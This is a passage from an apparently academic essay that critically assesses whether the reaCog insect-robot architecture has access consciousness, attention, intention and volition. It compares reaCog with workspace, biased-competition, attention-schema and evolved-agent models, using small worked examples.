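Cruse and Schilling distinguish representations used nonconsciously, which work only within their own context, from conscious ones, which can help with whatever problem has come up. reaCog's modules are tied to their contexts until a problem arises. The attention controller can then select most of them. Cruse and Schilling conclude that all the modules it can select are globally accessible and possible elements of access consciousness.

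The simulated deadlock supports the claim about selection, since the search found a module from the wrong context and used it successfully. The range of this access is less certain. The tests involved only walking, so they showed that a leg movement from one kind of walking could be used in another, but not that a memory from one task could help with a different task. To show that, the search would have to use something like Navinet's outbound landmarks when the agent is lost on its way home.

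Broadcast is harder to find, because the winning unit's signal switches on only one module. The signal carries no information about where the hind leg is, why the robot has stopped or what the step should achieve, and it does not go to the other leg controllers. In the deadlock, the backward step was already accessible and the search then accessed it, but the attention controller did not broadcast it.

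The controller also selects the wrong kind of thing for Block's definition, which concerns whether reasoning and action can use contents, such as the fact that the left hind leg is too far back. The controller selects stepping modules, which might use such a fact.

The body model is a better candidate for a workspace. All six leg controllers share it, so when the middle leg steps back in the simulation, the hind leg can respond to the change. But all the legs contribute to the body model at once, so there is no competition to enter it, and each leg controller works mostly with the angles of its own leg. Selection and sharing therefore happen in different parts of reaCog and apply to different information.

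Cruse and Schilling could correctly answer that the loop through the body model joins the two, since the selected step changes the posture and the new posture affects every leg. But the real body does the same, and nobody would call it a broadcast when one leg of a table sinks into soft ground and the load on the other three changes.

A published checklist gives a similar result. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Patrick Butlin and colleagues derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and use them to judge how likely it is that a particular AI system is conscious. They are interested in experience, but their four workspace indicators describe an architecture and can serve as a test of access too. Each is more demanding than the one before:

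| Indicator | reaCog |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules that can work in parallel | Met: the leg controllers run side by side |
| A workspace of limited capacity, with attention selecting what enters | Partly met: only one module wins, but its content does not enter a workspace |
| Broadcast of the workspace's content to all modules | Not clearly met |
| Attention that depends on the system's state and can query modules in succession for a complex task | Partly met: the search depends on the state and tries modules in turn |

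reaCog's search takes account of the robot's state, but from a failed test it keeps only the fact that the module failed, so it cannot combine findings from different tests. By contrast, someone planning a dinner party can look in the fridge, remember that one guest is vegetarian and use both facts to choose a dish.

How much a partial score matters depends on which systems workspace theory applies to. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious reading of the theory. On the cautious reading, the theory is only that a broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, so it doesn't settle whether a robot is conscious. On the ambitious reading, competing modules and broadcast are evidence of consciousness wherever they occur. This reading applies even to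 very small systems, including a workspace with only two outer neurons that critics use as a counterexample.

### Contents that stay in place

The objection that reaCog never moves a content into a workspace assumes that contents have to move. Van der Velde (2018) argued in *In Situ Representations and Access Consciousness in Neural Blackboard or Workspace Architectures* that in the brain they do not. On his account, the concept of an apple is a web of neurons spread over the areas that deal with the fruit's shape, its name and the act of eating it. Activating one part of the web can activate the rest. The brain could hardly copy such a web and send it elsewhere, so the representation stays where it is (*in situ*) and the workspace provides a temporary path to it.

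For the phrase "red apple", the web for "apple" connects temporarily to a unit in a field for nouns, and the web for "red" connects to a unit in a field for adjectives. A gated link joins the two units. The question "What colour is the apple?" activates "apple" and opens the gate to adjectives. Activity then flows to "red", and from there to the word or a pointing movement. Each answer can activate further questions. According to van der Velde, a continuous process of such queries and answers could be the basis of access consciousness.

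Van der Velde contrasted this with a model by Kriete and colleagues that works more like a computer. It stores codes for "red" and "apple" in separate memory locations in the prefrontal cortex and keeps a list of their addresses. To answer the same question, the network has to look up the address of the colour and then open that location. Until it does, the code for "red" cannot affect anything else. Van der Velde concluded that such representations cannot play a direct role in access consciousness, and that conscious robots would need a different computing architecture from the usual one.

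That conclusion seems too strong. A closed memory location is not being accessed, but its content is still accessible if a question can open it. The extra step changes how access works, making retrieval slower and more dependent on a controller, but it doesn't show that there is no access.

reaCog fits van der Velde's picture in one respect. Its modules stay where they are, and the attention controller never copies a stepping routine into another part of the network. It could therefore have a workspace without having a separate stage. But van der Velde also requires that the representations themselves drive the process and that temporary links express relations between them, such as that the apple is red. In reaCog, a search network outside the modules switches them on, and it forms no such links. If the question is "Which movement will restore stability?", reaCog has no path that leads to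 the answer. It has to try one movement after another.

### Two formal definitions of broadcast

The Conscious Turing Machine, by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, provides a definition of "broadcast", which so far has only been described. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, the model was meant to clarify Baars's theatre model and to give the study of consciousness a framework from theoretical computer science.

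The machine has many processors and a short-term memory that holds a single chunk of information. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits a chunk to a knockout tournament. Chunks compete in pairs, and the winners move up until one enters short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors at once. The machine is conscious of a chunk, in the Blums' sense, when all the processors receive this broadcast.

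For $n$ processors the tournament needs only $n-1$ matches. Chance decides each match, but stronger chunks are more likely to win. Suppose four chunks have strengths 6, 2, 1 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 6/8 and carries their combined strength of 8 into the final, where it wins with probability 8/10. Its overall chance is

$$\frac{6}{8} \times \frac{8}{10} = \frac{6}{10}$$

which is exactly its share of the total strength. It would have the same chance from any other starting place in the tournament. In reaCog, by contrast, the search favours modules near the trouble.

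By this definition, reaCog does not broadcast. It selects a single winner, but no chunk of information goes from the winner to all the modules.

Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, asks which part of a network, if any, acts as a workspace, given the network's wiring. A candidate part must receive activity from the rest of the network, transform it and send it back. The matrix $B$ contains the connections into the candidate, $A$ those inside it and $C$ those leading out. The shortest route through the candidate is $CB$, and longer ones are $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on. Kanai combines these routes into one larger matrix and uses it to measure how much activity passes through the candidate and along how many independent routes.

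Two modules, X and Y, and a candidate with two units are enough to see why it is not sufficient to count connections. Consider only the shortest route:

- **A mediator.** One unit carries signals from X to Y and the other from Y to X. Then $CB = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, and each module receives the other's signal. There are two independent routes.
- **A dense hub.** Both units receive from both modules and send to both. Then $CB = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$. A signal of 1 from X has the same effect as a signal of 1 from Y, so the hub has more connections but only one independent route.
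- **A receiver beside a sender.** One unit receives from both modules, the other sends to both, and the two are not linked. Then $CB = 0$, and because $A$ is also zero, no longer route exists either.

Kanai tested the full measure on an artificial network of 64 nodes, with 48 specialist nodes in four modules, four mediators, four nodes that mainly sent, four that mainly received and a dense hub of four. The measure picked out the mediators. He then applied it to brain recordings from four macaques before, during and after anaesthesia. Deep anaesthesia strengthened the overall transfer of activity, but the patterns that a candidate received were less similar to those it could send on. A strong flow of activity is therefore not enough to identify a workspace. Kanai presents the macaque analysis as a check on whether the measure works with real data rather than as a test of workspace theory.

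reaCog would probably do better under Kanai's definition than under the Blums'. Signals from the active modules enter its attention controller and affect which other module it switches on. The controller could therefore count as a mediator during a search, though not during ordinary walking, when it is inactive. The body model would be a candidate at both times, since it receives from all the legs and sends something different back to each. Kanai's definition allows this because it does not require a single winner or one message for everyone. The Conscious Turing Machine requires both.

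Such measures are most useful for networks whose wiring nobody designed by hand. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI* (2025) uses a "Global Broadcast Index" to measure how widely information spreads through an artificial agent. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) examines the designed architecture of language agents, programs built around a language model, and suggests that researchers could also look for behaviour that a workspace would produce, such as missing the second of two stimuli in quick succession. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like structure inside a large language model, which has billions of connections whose strengths are set by training. Cruse and Schilling chose reaCog's connections themselves, so researchers can check its wiring diagram for a workspace.

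## Attention

Cruse and Schilling called reaCog's search layer the "attention controller" because it lets the robot concentrate on one behaviour. They also found two other kinds of attention in the network. All three select something, but much of what reaCog selects is movement. Psychologists mostly use "attention" for selecting what to perceive.

### Biased competition

Cruse and Schilling take their definition of attention from the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan, who in 1995 described visual attention as a competition among objects in view for the visual system's limited capacity. Attending to an object means that it has won. Two kinds of influence bias the result. *Bottom-up* influences come from the stimulus, such as a flash or a sudden movement. *Top-down* influences come from the task or the perceiver's state. For example, someone who has lost her keys tends to notice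 small metal things.

Desimone and Duncan relied partly on recordings from single neurons in monkeys. When two objects lie in the region a neuron responds to and the monkey attends to one of them, the neuron responds much as if the other were absent.

Two units are enough to show how a small bias can have such a large effect. Let unit R stand for a red cup and unit G for a green one. Each unit keeps its activation, adds its input $I$ and subtracts the activation of its rival, within limits of 0 and 1:

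$$a_R^{\text{new}} = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; a_R + I_R - a_G\right)\right)$$

The rule for G is the same with the letters exchanged. If both cups provide an input of 0.5, both units go to 0.5 and stay there. Now suppose the task is to find the red cup, which adds 0.1 to the input of R:

| Step | R | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

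The task changed one input by a fifth, and after four steps the green cup has no effect. The same bias lets R win if the green cup is slightly brighter and provides an input of 0.55. If the green cup lights up and provides 0.8, G wins despite the task, so an irrelevant stimulus can still win a biased competition if it is strong enough.

### Three kinds of attention in reaCog

The first kind of attention is bottom-up. Once ground contact has switched a leg from swing to stance, the leg controller ignores input that matters only for swing. Cruse and Schilling count this as attention.

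However, the two units that compete here represent movements. The contact signal favours one movement, and that movement determines which input is selected, much as putting a car into reverse switches on the rear camera. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) defines attention broadly as selecting some of the available information and excluding the rest. The leg controller meets that definition, but it meets Desimone and Duncan's only loosely, because its inputs don't compete with each other.

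Navinet, reaCog's navigation network, is a better example of selecting input, because it uses only the landmarks that belong to the current goal. Cruse and Schilling call this top-down attention. Selecting input can also simplify a controller. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* compares a robot architecture that uses all the available information with one that attends selectively, and argues for the selective one because processing all the information at once requires a much more complex system.

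Navinet still differs from a biased competition because it completely excludes irrelevant landmarks. No irrelevant landmark, however conspicuous, can divert the network from its goal, whereas a loud enough noise can distract someone absorbed in a book. Navinet comes closer to biased competition when two relevant landmarks are active at once, since the newer one can take over from the older.

The third kind is the attention controller, which selects a new behaviour when the robot is stuck. It involves real competition with a single winner, but the competitors are stepping modules. During the deadlock, its search for a new behaviour did not make the network process the hind leg's position more thoroughly. Desimone and Duncan's definition, strictly applied, does not cover this controller.

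The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, whom Cruse and Schilling cite, had already used the word "attention" more widely. They proposed that familiar actions compete without supervision, and that an attentional system biases the competition when a situation is new or a habit has to be overcome. On this view, people can attend to actions as well as objects, and reaCog's controller does roughly what the attentional system does.

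Cruse and Schilling describe the controller as "a special type of top-down attention", but this is doubtful. In the tested version, the bias comes from random noise and the location of the problem, which is sensory information. A top-down bias would favour modules that are likely to restore the robot's balance. In reaCog, that goal matters only after the competition, when the body model tests the winning module.

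### Catching two falling objects

In 2000, Andrew Slocum, Douglas Downey and Randall Beer evolved small networks for a task that requires attending to one of two objects. A simulated agent moves left and right along the ground while two circles fall towards it at different speeds. It has to catch the faster one first and then reach the other before it lands. When the agent is between the circles, it must move left to reach one and right to reach the other.

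Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer, in *May We Have Your Attention*, ran the task again and analysed it in detail. Their agent had nine distance sensors covering an angle of 30 degrees, each connected to a sensory unit. Two motor units controlled its speed, and between zero and twelve further units, called interneurons, lay in between. Each unit changed gradually according to

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j} w_{ji}\, \sigma\big(g_j(y_j + \theta_j)\big) + I_i$$

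Here $y_i$ is the state of the unit, $w_{ji}$ the weight of the connection from unit $j$, and $I_i$ the input from a sensor. The function $\sigma$ turns a state into an output between 0 and 1; $g$ sets how steeply the output rises, and $\theta$ sets the level at which it rises. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the unit changes. A slow unit keeps a trace of earlier input, and loops between interneurons can keep it longer.

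A program evolved the weights. It began with 100 random networks and scored them on how close they came to the landing objects. It then copied the best two unchanged and filled the other places with mutated versions of successful networks. It repeated the scoring and replacement for 9,000 generations.

Goldenberg and colleagues expected the task to need many interneurons, since earlier work had suggested ten. But the best agent with two did nearly as well as the best with ten. They then found that the trials differed greatly. About 31 per cent needed only simple reactions. In 39 per cent, the second object was out of view when the first landed, so the agent had to move towards something it could not sense. In about one trial in a thousand, the faster object overtook the slower one while the two were too far apart for the agent to see both. The following figures show how often three of the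 agents caught both objects:

| Agent | All trials | Unseen overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, ten interneurons | 99% | 20% |
| Best agent with two interneurons | 97% | 68% |
| An agent with four interneurons | 92% | 89% |

The best agent apparently followed the closer object whenever it could not keep both in view. This strategy almost always works, and the cases where it fails rarely came up during evolution. Another agent with four interneurons used an even simpler rule. It followed the closer object and then kept moving in the same direction. It caught both objects in 97 per cent of the trials where this rule works, but in only 46 per cent of those where it had to turn back.

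A high average score is therefore weak evidence of attention. The two-interneuron agent is stronger evidence because it did fairly well on every type of trial, but it was the only one of 16 agents evolved at that size to do so. Two interneurons can be enough for this kind of selection, though evolution rarely finds the right weights.

Ward and Ward, in *Selective attention in linked, minimally cognitive agents*, examined how such an agent ignores an object. They evolved a version with eight interneurons, 17 units in all, and dropped the objects straight down. After catching the first object, the agent hesitated before moving to the second, for about 36 time steps if the second object was in view and about 28 if it was not.

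This seems odd because a visible object should be easier to reach. Ward and Ward explain it by *reactive inhibition*: the more strongly an object attracts a response, the more the network has to inhibit that response, and the longer the inhibition takes to wear off. They also found a signal among the interneurons that suppressed responses to a conspicuous second object. In a similar game, people paused for about 120 milliseconds after the first catch, and for longer when the second object was in view or bright red.

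These agents fit the definition of biased competition better than reaCog does. Two objects compete for control, their positions and movements influence which one wins, and the network's state changes the winner after the first catch. But selecting an object is almost the same as selecting a movement in these agents, because they can ignore an object only by stopping it from driving the motors. The foraging robots in *Selective attention enables action selection* also evolved the ability to choose between conflicting actions without a specialised mechanism for doing so. reaCog, by contrast, has a special mechanism for choosing actions but no comparable one for choosing what to sense.

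Larger networks can also develop attention without a dedicated module. UCSB's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* describes image-processing networks in which training alone produced effects of covert attention, which in people means attending to a place without looking at it.

### Agents with a model of their own attention

A system can direct attention without representing where its attention is. According to attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano first proposed in 2011, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and uses that model to control attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement.

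In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether such a model helps. Their agent also had to catch a falling ball, on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. At each step, every pixel without the ball had a 50 per cent chance of turning black, which made the ball hard to find. The noise disappeared only inside a movable 3-by-3-pixel window, the "spotlight" of attention. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was but contained no information about the ball.

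Each game lasted ten steps. The window started on the ball, and the agent then had to move both the window and a paddle. At each step, the agent gained half a point if the ball was in the window and lost half a point if it wasn't. It also gained two points for catching the ball or lost two for missing it. The network had three layers of 200 units and a memory of the earlier steps in the game. It began with random weights and learned from its scores over 150,000 games. Wilterson and Graziano trained five such agents, with very similar results.

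With the schema, the agents scored about 3.5 out of 5 on tracking, meaning the window contained the ball in 8.5 of the ten steps on average. They caught the ball in about 70 per cent of games. Agents trained without the schema scored only about 0.4 on tracking, or 5.4 steps out of ten, and were also poor at catching. Switching the schema off after training also greatly reduced performance.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that even the agents without a schema had the information they needed, because the window shows up as a clear patch in a noisy picture. They concede that a larger network or more training might have made the schema unnecessary. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit model of attention makes learning much easier for a network of this size, but not that controlling attention requires one.

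Since Wilterson and Graziano had supplied the schema ready-made, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent could learn one. They gave it a second grid with a black square that it could move independently of the window. The square had no effect on vision, and nothing in the rewards told the agent what to do with it. In this version the best possible scores were 4 for tracking and 2 for catching:

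| Condition | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Agent trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square as an inexact marker of its attention. When Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to work out the position of the attention window, it was right 60 per cent of the time from the picture alone and 81 per cent of the time when it also had the square. The inexact marker was as useful to the agent as an exact copy of the window's position.

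The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. If every pixel outside the window is black, the window is obvious and the agent hardly needs the square. Piefke and colleagues had also removed the earlier agents' memory, and they note that an agent with a memory might cope better without a schema than theirs did.

Other work has applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), agents with a schema were better at judging what other agents were attending to, and their attention was easier for others to judge. They also did better at a task in which two agents painted a scene together. The schema improved performance only on tasks of this kind. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds a schema module into the transformer.

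reaCog has a model of its body but none of its attention, at least in Graziano's sense. Piefke and colleagues use a weaker criterion, under which a schema is anything in the additional grid that carries information about the state of attention. If one applied this criterion to reaCog, the layer that records which modules the search has already tried might almost qualify. It contains information about earlier selections, and the search uses that information to choose the next module. But it does not represent the current selection in a form that the rest of the network can use, and it predicts nothing.

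Graziano's theory also treats the schema as the source of people's belief that they have subjective experience. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to whether their agent is conscious, because it has a simple version of the information on which people base that belief but cannot report it. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) cites an objection by David Chalmers and François Kammerer that a simplified model would explain why people's picture of their own awareness is incomplete, but not why experience seems impossible to reduce to anything else.

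### Attention and access

Attention and access are easy to confuse because people can usually report what they attend to. In 2007 the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued that attention and consciousness are separate processes and that each can occur without the other.

Evidence for attention without consciousness includes experiments in which a picture shown to one eye can draw attention to its location even though flashing patterns shown to the other eye keep it out of awareness. The evidence for consciousness without attention is that people can tell whether a photograph at the edge of their vision contains an animal while a difficult task in the centre occupies their attention. This evidence is weaker, since the central task may leave some attention free. Haladjian and Montemayor, in *On the evolution of conscious attention*, think that attention and consciousness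 are separate, but not completely.

The studies that Wilterson and Graziano review suggest that people lose top-down control of their attention to a stimulus when they are unaware of it. The stimulus can still attract their attention, but they cannot keep attending to it when it matters, suppress it when it distracts them, or shift attention to one side of it. Because such experiments rely largely on what people can report and do, they are evidence about access at least as much as about experience.

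Controlling a movement is not enough for access either. Cruse and Schilling describe an experiment by Ulrich Ansorge and colleagues in which people learned to press a button for a circle but not for a square. The experimenters then showed a circle for about 30 milliseconds, followed by a square for longer. The participants reported seeing only the square, yet they pressed the button. Cruse and Schilling suggest that a process can trigger a movement at a low threshold but must reach a higher one to enter experience, and that only then can it keep competing processes out of experience. The units in reaCog inhibit one another at any level of activation, so the network has no equivalent of the higher threshold.

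According to Cruse and Schilling, attention selects what may become accessible. The attention controller gives reaCog the global accessibility described earlier, which they call "global availability" in *Mental States as Emergent Properties*.

This account separates attention from access in two ways. A module can be accessible when nothing is attending to it, as all the selectable modules are while the robot walks normally. A signal can also receive attention without becoming accessible to the whole system. For example, ground contact changes how one leg handles its input, but the robot cannot use that information for an unrelated purpose. Similarly, the agent that catches falling objects selects one object and uses its position to steer, but cannot use that information for anything else.

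reaCog doesn't allow the other half of Koch and Tsuchiya's argument. A module can be accessible without attention, but in a deadlock the robot cannot use a module from another context until the attention controller selects it.

### Attention to practised movements

In reaCog, Walknet controls ordinary steps, and the attention controller becomes active only when walking gets stuck. Cruse and Schilling describe these as automatic and access-conscious control, respectively. Driving involves a similar division. A learner has to think about the clutch and can hardly hold a conversation, but a year later she changes gear while talking and may not remember doing it.

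In people, attention can also harm a practised skill. The psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) asked experienced golfers to putt while either attending to their swing or listening for a particular tone, which took attention away from the putt. The golfers putted more accurately when listening for the tone.

A second experiment compared novice and experienced footballers as they dribbled a ball around cones. They either listened for a particular word or kept track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. With the right foot, experienced players did better when listening for the word, whereas novices did better when attending to the foot. With their less practised left foot, experienced players also did better when attending to the foot. The benefit of attending to a movement therefore depends on how well someone has learned that movement, not just on their general experience.

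reaCog reproduces the first part of this pattern, in that unfamiliar behaviour needs the attention controller and familiar behaviour does not. But its tested search network does not turn a new step into a practised one, because it does not store the solution after using it. The Stroop network described earlier models that transition better, since with practice it no longer needed its workspace.

reaCog does not reproduce the harm that attention does to a skill. Planning interrupts walking, but only because both need the body model and the robot has to stand still. Attention impaired a movement that the golfers were carrying out, but reaCog's attention controller cannot do this because it cannot select a module that is already running.

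## Intention and volition

Intention needs a definition separate from attention because a person can attend to one thing while intending another. For example, a golfer who listens for a tone while she putts still intends to hole the ball. Cruse and Schilling attribute both intention and volition to reaCog. They define an intention as something that directs an action towards a goal, and volition as the mechanisms that make an action voluntary. They took these definitions from the philosophers Michael Bratman and Elisabeth Pacherie and the psychologist Thomas Goschke.

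### Kinds of intention

Bratman distinguished future-directed from present-directed intentions. Someone who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Friday has a future-directed intention. It settles the matter for the time being, so she turns down an invitation for Friday and looks up the bus. On Friday, as she walks into the dentist's office, her intention is present-directed. Pacherie added motor intentions, which guide the details of a movement, such as how far her hand turns the door handle. According to Pacherie, present-directed intentions, unlike motor intentions, are under conscious or rational control.

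Cruse and Schilling place motor intentions in the reactive part of reaCog. They find present-directed intentions in what they call cognitive decisions, in which reaCog selects an unusual step through search and simulation. They exclude future-directed intentions because reaCog deals only with problems in its current walking. In their 2015 paper, they suggested that a version able to plan with Navinet, the navigation network, would have future-directed intentions too. For example, it might decide to visit food source B after food source A. Navinet currently has no way to mark a goal as one to pursue later.

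Future-directed intentions also have to persist while a person does other things. People can even put an unsolved problem aside and find the answer later, which psychologists call incubation. Cruse and Schilling note that reaCog cannot do this because it has to stop walking to search for a solution.

### The chosen food source

The main argument for intention uses a definition by Goschke, for whom intentions are "causal preconditions explaining why a particular stimulus triggers a particular action". It runs roughly as follows:

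1. An intention is an internal condition that explains why a stimulus leads to one action rather than another.
2. An attractor state of a network can be such a condition.
3. When Navinet has selected a food source, its motivation units are in an attractor state that determines which landmarks can change the agent's direction.
4. This state directs the agent's behaviour towards a goal, namely the food source.
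5. The agent therefore has an intention.

Cruse and Schilling's second premise relies on an image that Goschke took from Kugler and colleagues, who wrote that intentions shape the "attractor landscape" of behaviour. This can be pictured as a ball lying in a landscape of valleys. A push sends the ball into one valley or another, depending on the slopes around it. An intention changes the slopes, so the same push has a different result.

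The third premise holds in the simulations, where a landmark from the outward journey had no effect on the way home. The first premise alone would count too many things as intentions. The position of a car's gear lever explains why pressing the accelerator moves the car backwards rather than forwards, and thirst explains why someone stops at a tap, but neither is an intention. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

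Navinet does fairly well here. Suppose that food source A lies 30 metres east of the nest and an obstacle forces the agent off its route, to a point 10 metres east and 5 metres north. Navinet subtracts this position from the stored one:

$$(30, 0) - (10, 5) = (20, -5)$$

The agent now heads 20 metres east and 5 metres south, using different movements to reach the same destination. An engineer could also find the stored vector in the network, alter it, and predict where the agent would go instead.

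The goal is also stable. An agent on its way to A does not switch to B until it finds A empty. This is a little like the dentist appointment, which settles what to do on Friday. But the agent persists because of units that inhibit one another, and it cannot consider whether it has good reasons to change its mind.

However, Cruse and Schilling's reading of Pacherie awkwardly classes Navinet's choice of a food source as a motor intention, alongside the details of a leg movement, because Navinet makes the choice without any search or simulation. Yet this choice is the most convincing example of an intention in the whole system. The backward step that ends the deadlock would count as a present-directed intention, although it concerns a single leg. The problem arises because Pacherie's classification depends on the kind of control involved, whereas Goschke's definition depends on how a state changes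 the response to a stimulus. Navinet has a lasting goal that organises its behaviour, which is enough for Goschke, but it lacks the rational control that Pacherie expects of a present-directed intention.

### Routine and willed action

Norman and Shallice's distinction between routine and willed action fits the golfer better. Their 1986 chapter described two levels of control. The lower level consists of *schemas*, learned programs for familiar actions such as filling a kettle or changing gear. Events in the surroundings and other schemas trigger them. Schemas that need the same hand or tool inhibit one another until one prevails, a process Norman and Shallice called *contention scheduling*.

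The upper level, the *supervisory attentional system*, biases this competition by exciting or inhibiting schemas, but it never controls a movement directly. An action is willed when this system has helped to select it. Routine actions don't need its help, even when they serve something the person wants.

The account explains a common kind of mistake. A man sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and finds himself on the road to his office. He intended to go to the supermarket the whole time, but at the junction the familiar view triggered the schema for driving to work. Because he was thinking about something else, nothing strengthened the weaker schema for turning left.

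Cruse and Schilling cite Norman and Shallice to support their view that planning can only work on top of a reactive system. reaCog corresponds closely to Norman and Shallice's model. Its modules resemble schemas, and the inhibition between its motivation units resembles contention scheduling. The attention controller activates a motivation unit, and the leg controllers produce the movement.

The correspondence is looser for the occasions that call for willed action. Norman and Shallice thought that people need the supervisory system for planning, troubleshooting, new or poorly learned actions, dangerous or difficult ones, and overcoming a strong habit or temptation. reaCog mainly handles troubleshooting. Its search begins only when the problem detector fires, so the robot cannot override a habit that is working well. Yet people often mean overriding such a habit when they speak of willpower.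 Someone on a diet who leaves a slice of cake on the plate could easily reach for it, but she holds back for the sake of another goal. The Stroop network comes somewhat closer, because its workspace suppresses the habit of reading the word, but it also needs errors to get started.

### The argument for volition

Goschke defines voluntary actions as actions that the immediate stimulus does not fully determine and that depend on mental representations of intended goals and anticipated effects. Cruse and Schilling apply this definition to reaCog's cognitive decisions:

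1. An action is voluntary if the present stimulus does not fix it and if it depends on a represented goal and on expected effects.
2. The sensors do not fix which unusual step reaCog takes, because noise influences the search.
3. Internal simulation supplies the expected effects.
4. The robot's goal is to remove the problem.
5. reaCog's unusual steps are therefore voluntary.

They leave open whether any feeling of willing goes with it, which in their view would depend on unknown properties of the neural activity.

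The third premise is the strongest. In reaCog, the prediction determines whether the robot takes the step, whereas a prediction in another network could have no effect on what the network does. In the deadlock, the first candidate made the simulated body unstable, so the real robot never tried it. Navinet steers the agent toward B without predicting what the agent will find there.

However, the robot uses the simulation only to test whether each step passes or fails. It takes the first step that passes, even if another would leave it standing more securely, whereas a hiker can imagine two ways across a stream and pick the drier one.

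### Goals and set points

The fourth premise is harder to assess. The problem detector turns off when the robot is stable again, but it is not obvious that this amounts to a represented goal. A thermostat also turns the heating off when the room reaches the set temperature, and few people would call this voluntary.

The thermostat has a clearer goal than reaCog in one respect. Its set point is a separate part with a dial, and turning the dial changes the temperature the thermostat maintains. reaCog has no such part for balance, and the rule for what counts as stable is built into the detector. When the detector fires, its signal represents a problem at a particular leg, but nothing in the network represents the stable posture the robot should reach.

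Cruse and Schilling might reply that they use "representation" in a broad sense. In 2015 they adopted a definition by the computer scientist Luc Steels, which covers any physical structure that correlates with aspects of the environment. The detector's signal correlates with instability, but a goal is a state that does not exist yet, and a correlation with the present situation cannot specify it. They also accept that a feedback controller may represent its goal only implicitly, but by that standard the thermostat represents a goal too.

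The better reply is that reaCog uses its stability check differently from a thermostat, which compares its set point with the actual temperature. During internal simulation, reaCog checks the stability of a posture that the robot has not taken up, and the result determines what the robot does next. The system can also reach stability in more than one way, whereas the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off.

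A more elaborate thermostat might be able to light a stove, close a window or draw the curtains. It would test these actions one at a time on a model of the house and carry out the first that brought the model to 20 degrees. If it closed the window, it would be natural to say that it did so in order to warm the room, because the predicted warmth explains the action. reaCog is goal-directed in the same way, which goes beyond what an ordinary thermostat does.

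In another respect, reaCog still does worse than a thermostat. A thermostat's error has a direction, so a room that is three degrees too cold gets more heat. reaCog's detector indicates where the trouble is, but not what kind of movement would help or how close the last attempt came to succeeding. The robot also cannot switch to a different criterion, for instance by lying down when its battery is low.

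reaCog therefore has a criterion of success, and calling it a represented goal stretches the term. Navinet has the opposite profile, with explicit goals and no prediction of effects. Goschke's definition asks for both in the same action, and the best examples of the two occur in different parts of the system. The planning version of Navinet that Cruse and Schilling propose could bring them together, since it would try out ways of reaching a stored location before setting off.

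### Why unpredictability is not enough

Cruse and Schilling change Goschke's definition when they restate it. They write that an outside observer cannot predict voluntary actions, and they find this unpredictability in reaCog because its search is partly random. In 2015 they added that the simulation guarantees a solution without revealing which one the robot will choose.

Unpredictability is a poor sign of volition. Nobody can predict a roulette wheel, which has no will. A woman who orders the same coffee every morning does so voluntarily, even if the barista starts making it when she walks in. Predictability also depends on what the observer knows. Programs usually produce "random" numbers with a formula and a starting value. An observer who had both could predict every step of a simulated robot that uses them, without changing how the robot controls itself.

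A small example separates what noise contributes from what testing contributes. Suppose that a robot in trouble can choose among ten steps, all equally likely to come up. One version makes the first step that comes up. Another tests each step on an accurate body model, rejects the failures and continues until one works. The observer knows which steps would work and guesses which one the robot will make:

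| Steps that work | No testing: robot falls | No testing: observer guesses correctly | Testing: robot falls | Testing: observer guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 of 10 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The robot that doesn't test is the least predictable, and its choice doesn't depend on the consequences. Testing makes the choice depend on its expected effects and also makes it easier to predict. If only one step works, noise changes the order in which the robot tests the steps but not its final action. An action can therefore meet Goschke's condition about expected effects and still be entirely predictable.

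Noise is useful in reaCog's search, but the robot would still plan if an engineer replaced the noise with a fixed list of steps to try in order. Its action would still depend on the body model and the record of failed attempts, as well as the present stimulus.

Cruse and Schilling compare the search to Darwinian evolution. Noise generates a step, as mutation produces a variant, and two rounds of selection follow, one in simulation and one on the real body. The comparison shows how a random step can lead to a suitable result, but it gives little support to the claim of volition, because natural selection also produces suitable results without goals or foresight. Natural selection acts on organisms that actually live or die, whereas reaCog also tests steps in simulation, and this simulated test makes the talk of volition plausible.

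### An equation for when to move

In reaCog, noise affects which step the robot takes, and the problem determines when the search starts. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) covers the opposite case, in which a person knows which movement to make but nothing determines when they make it.

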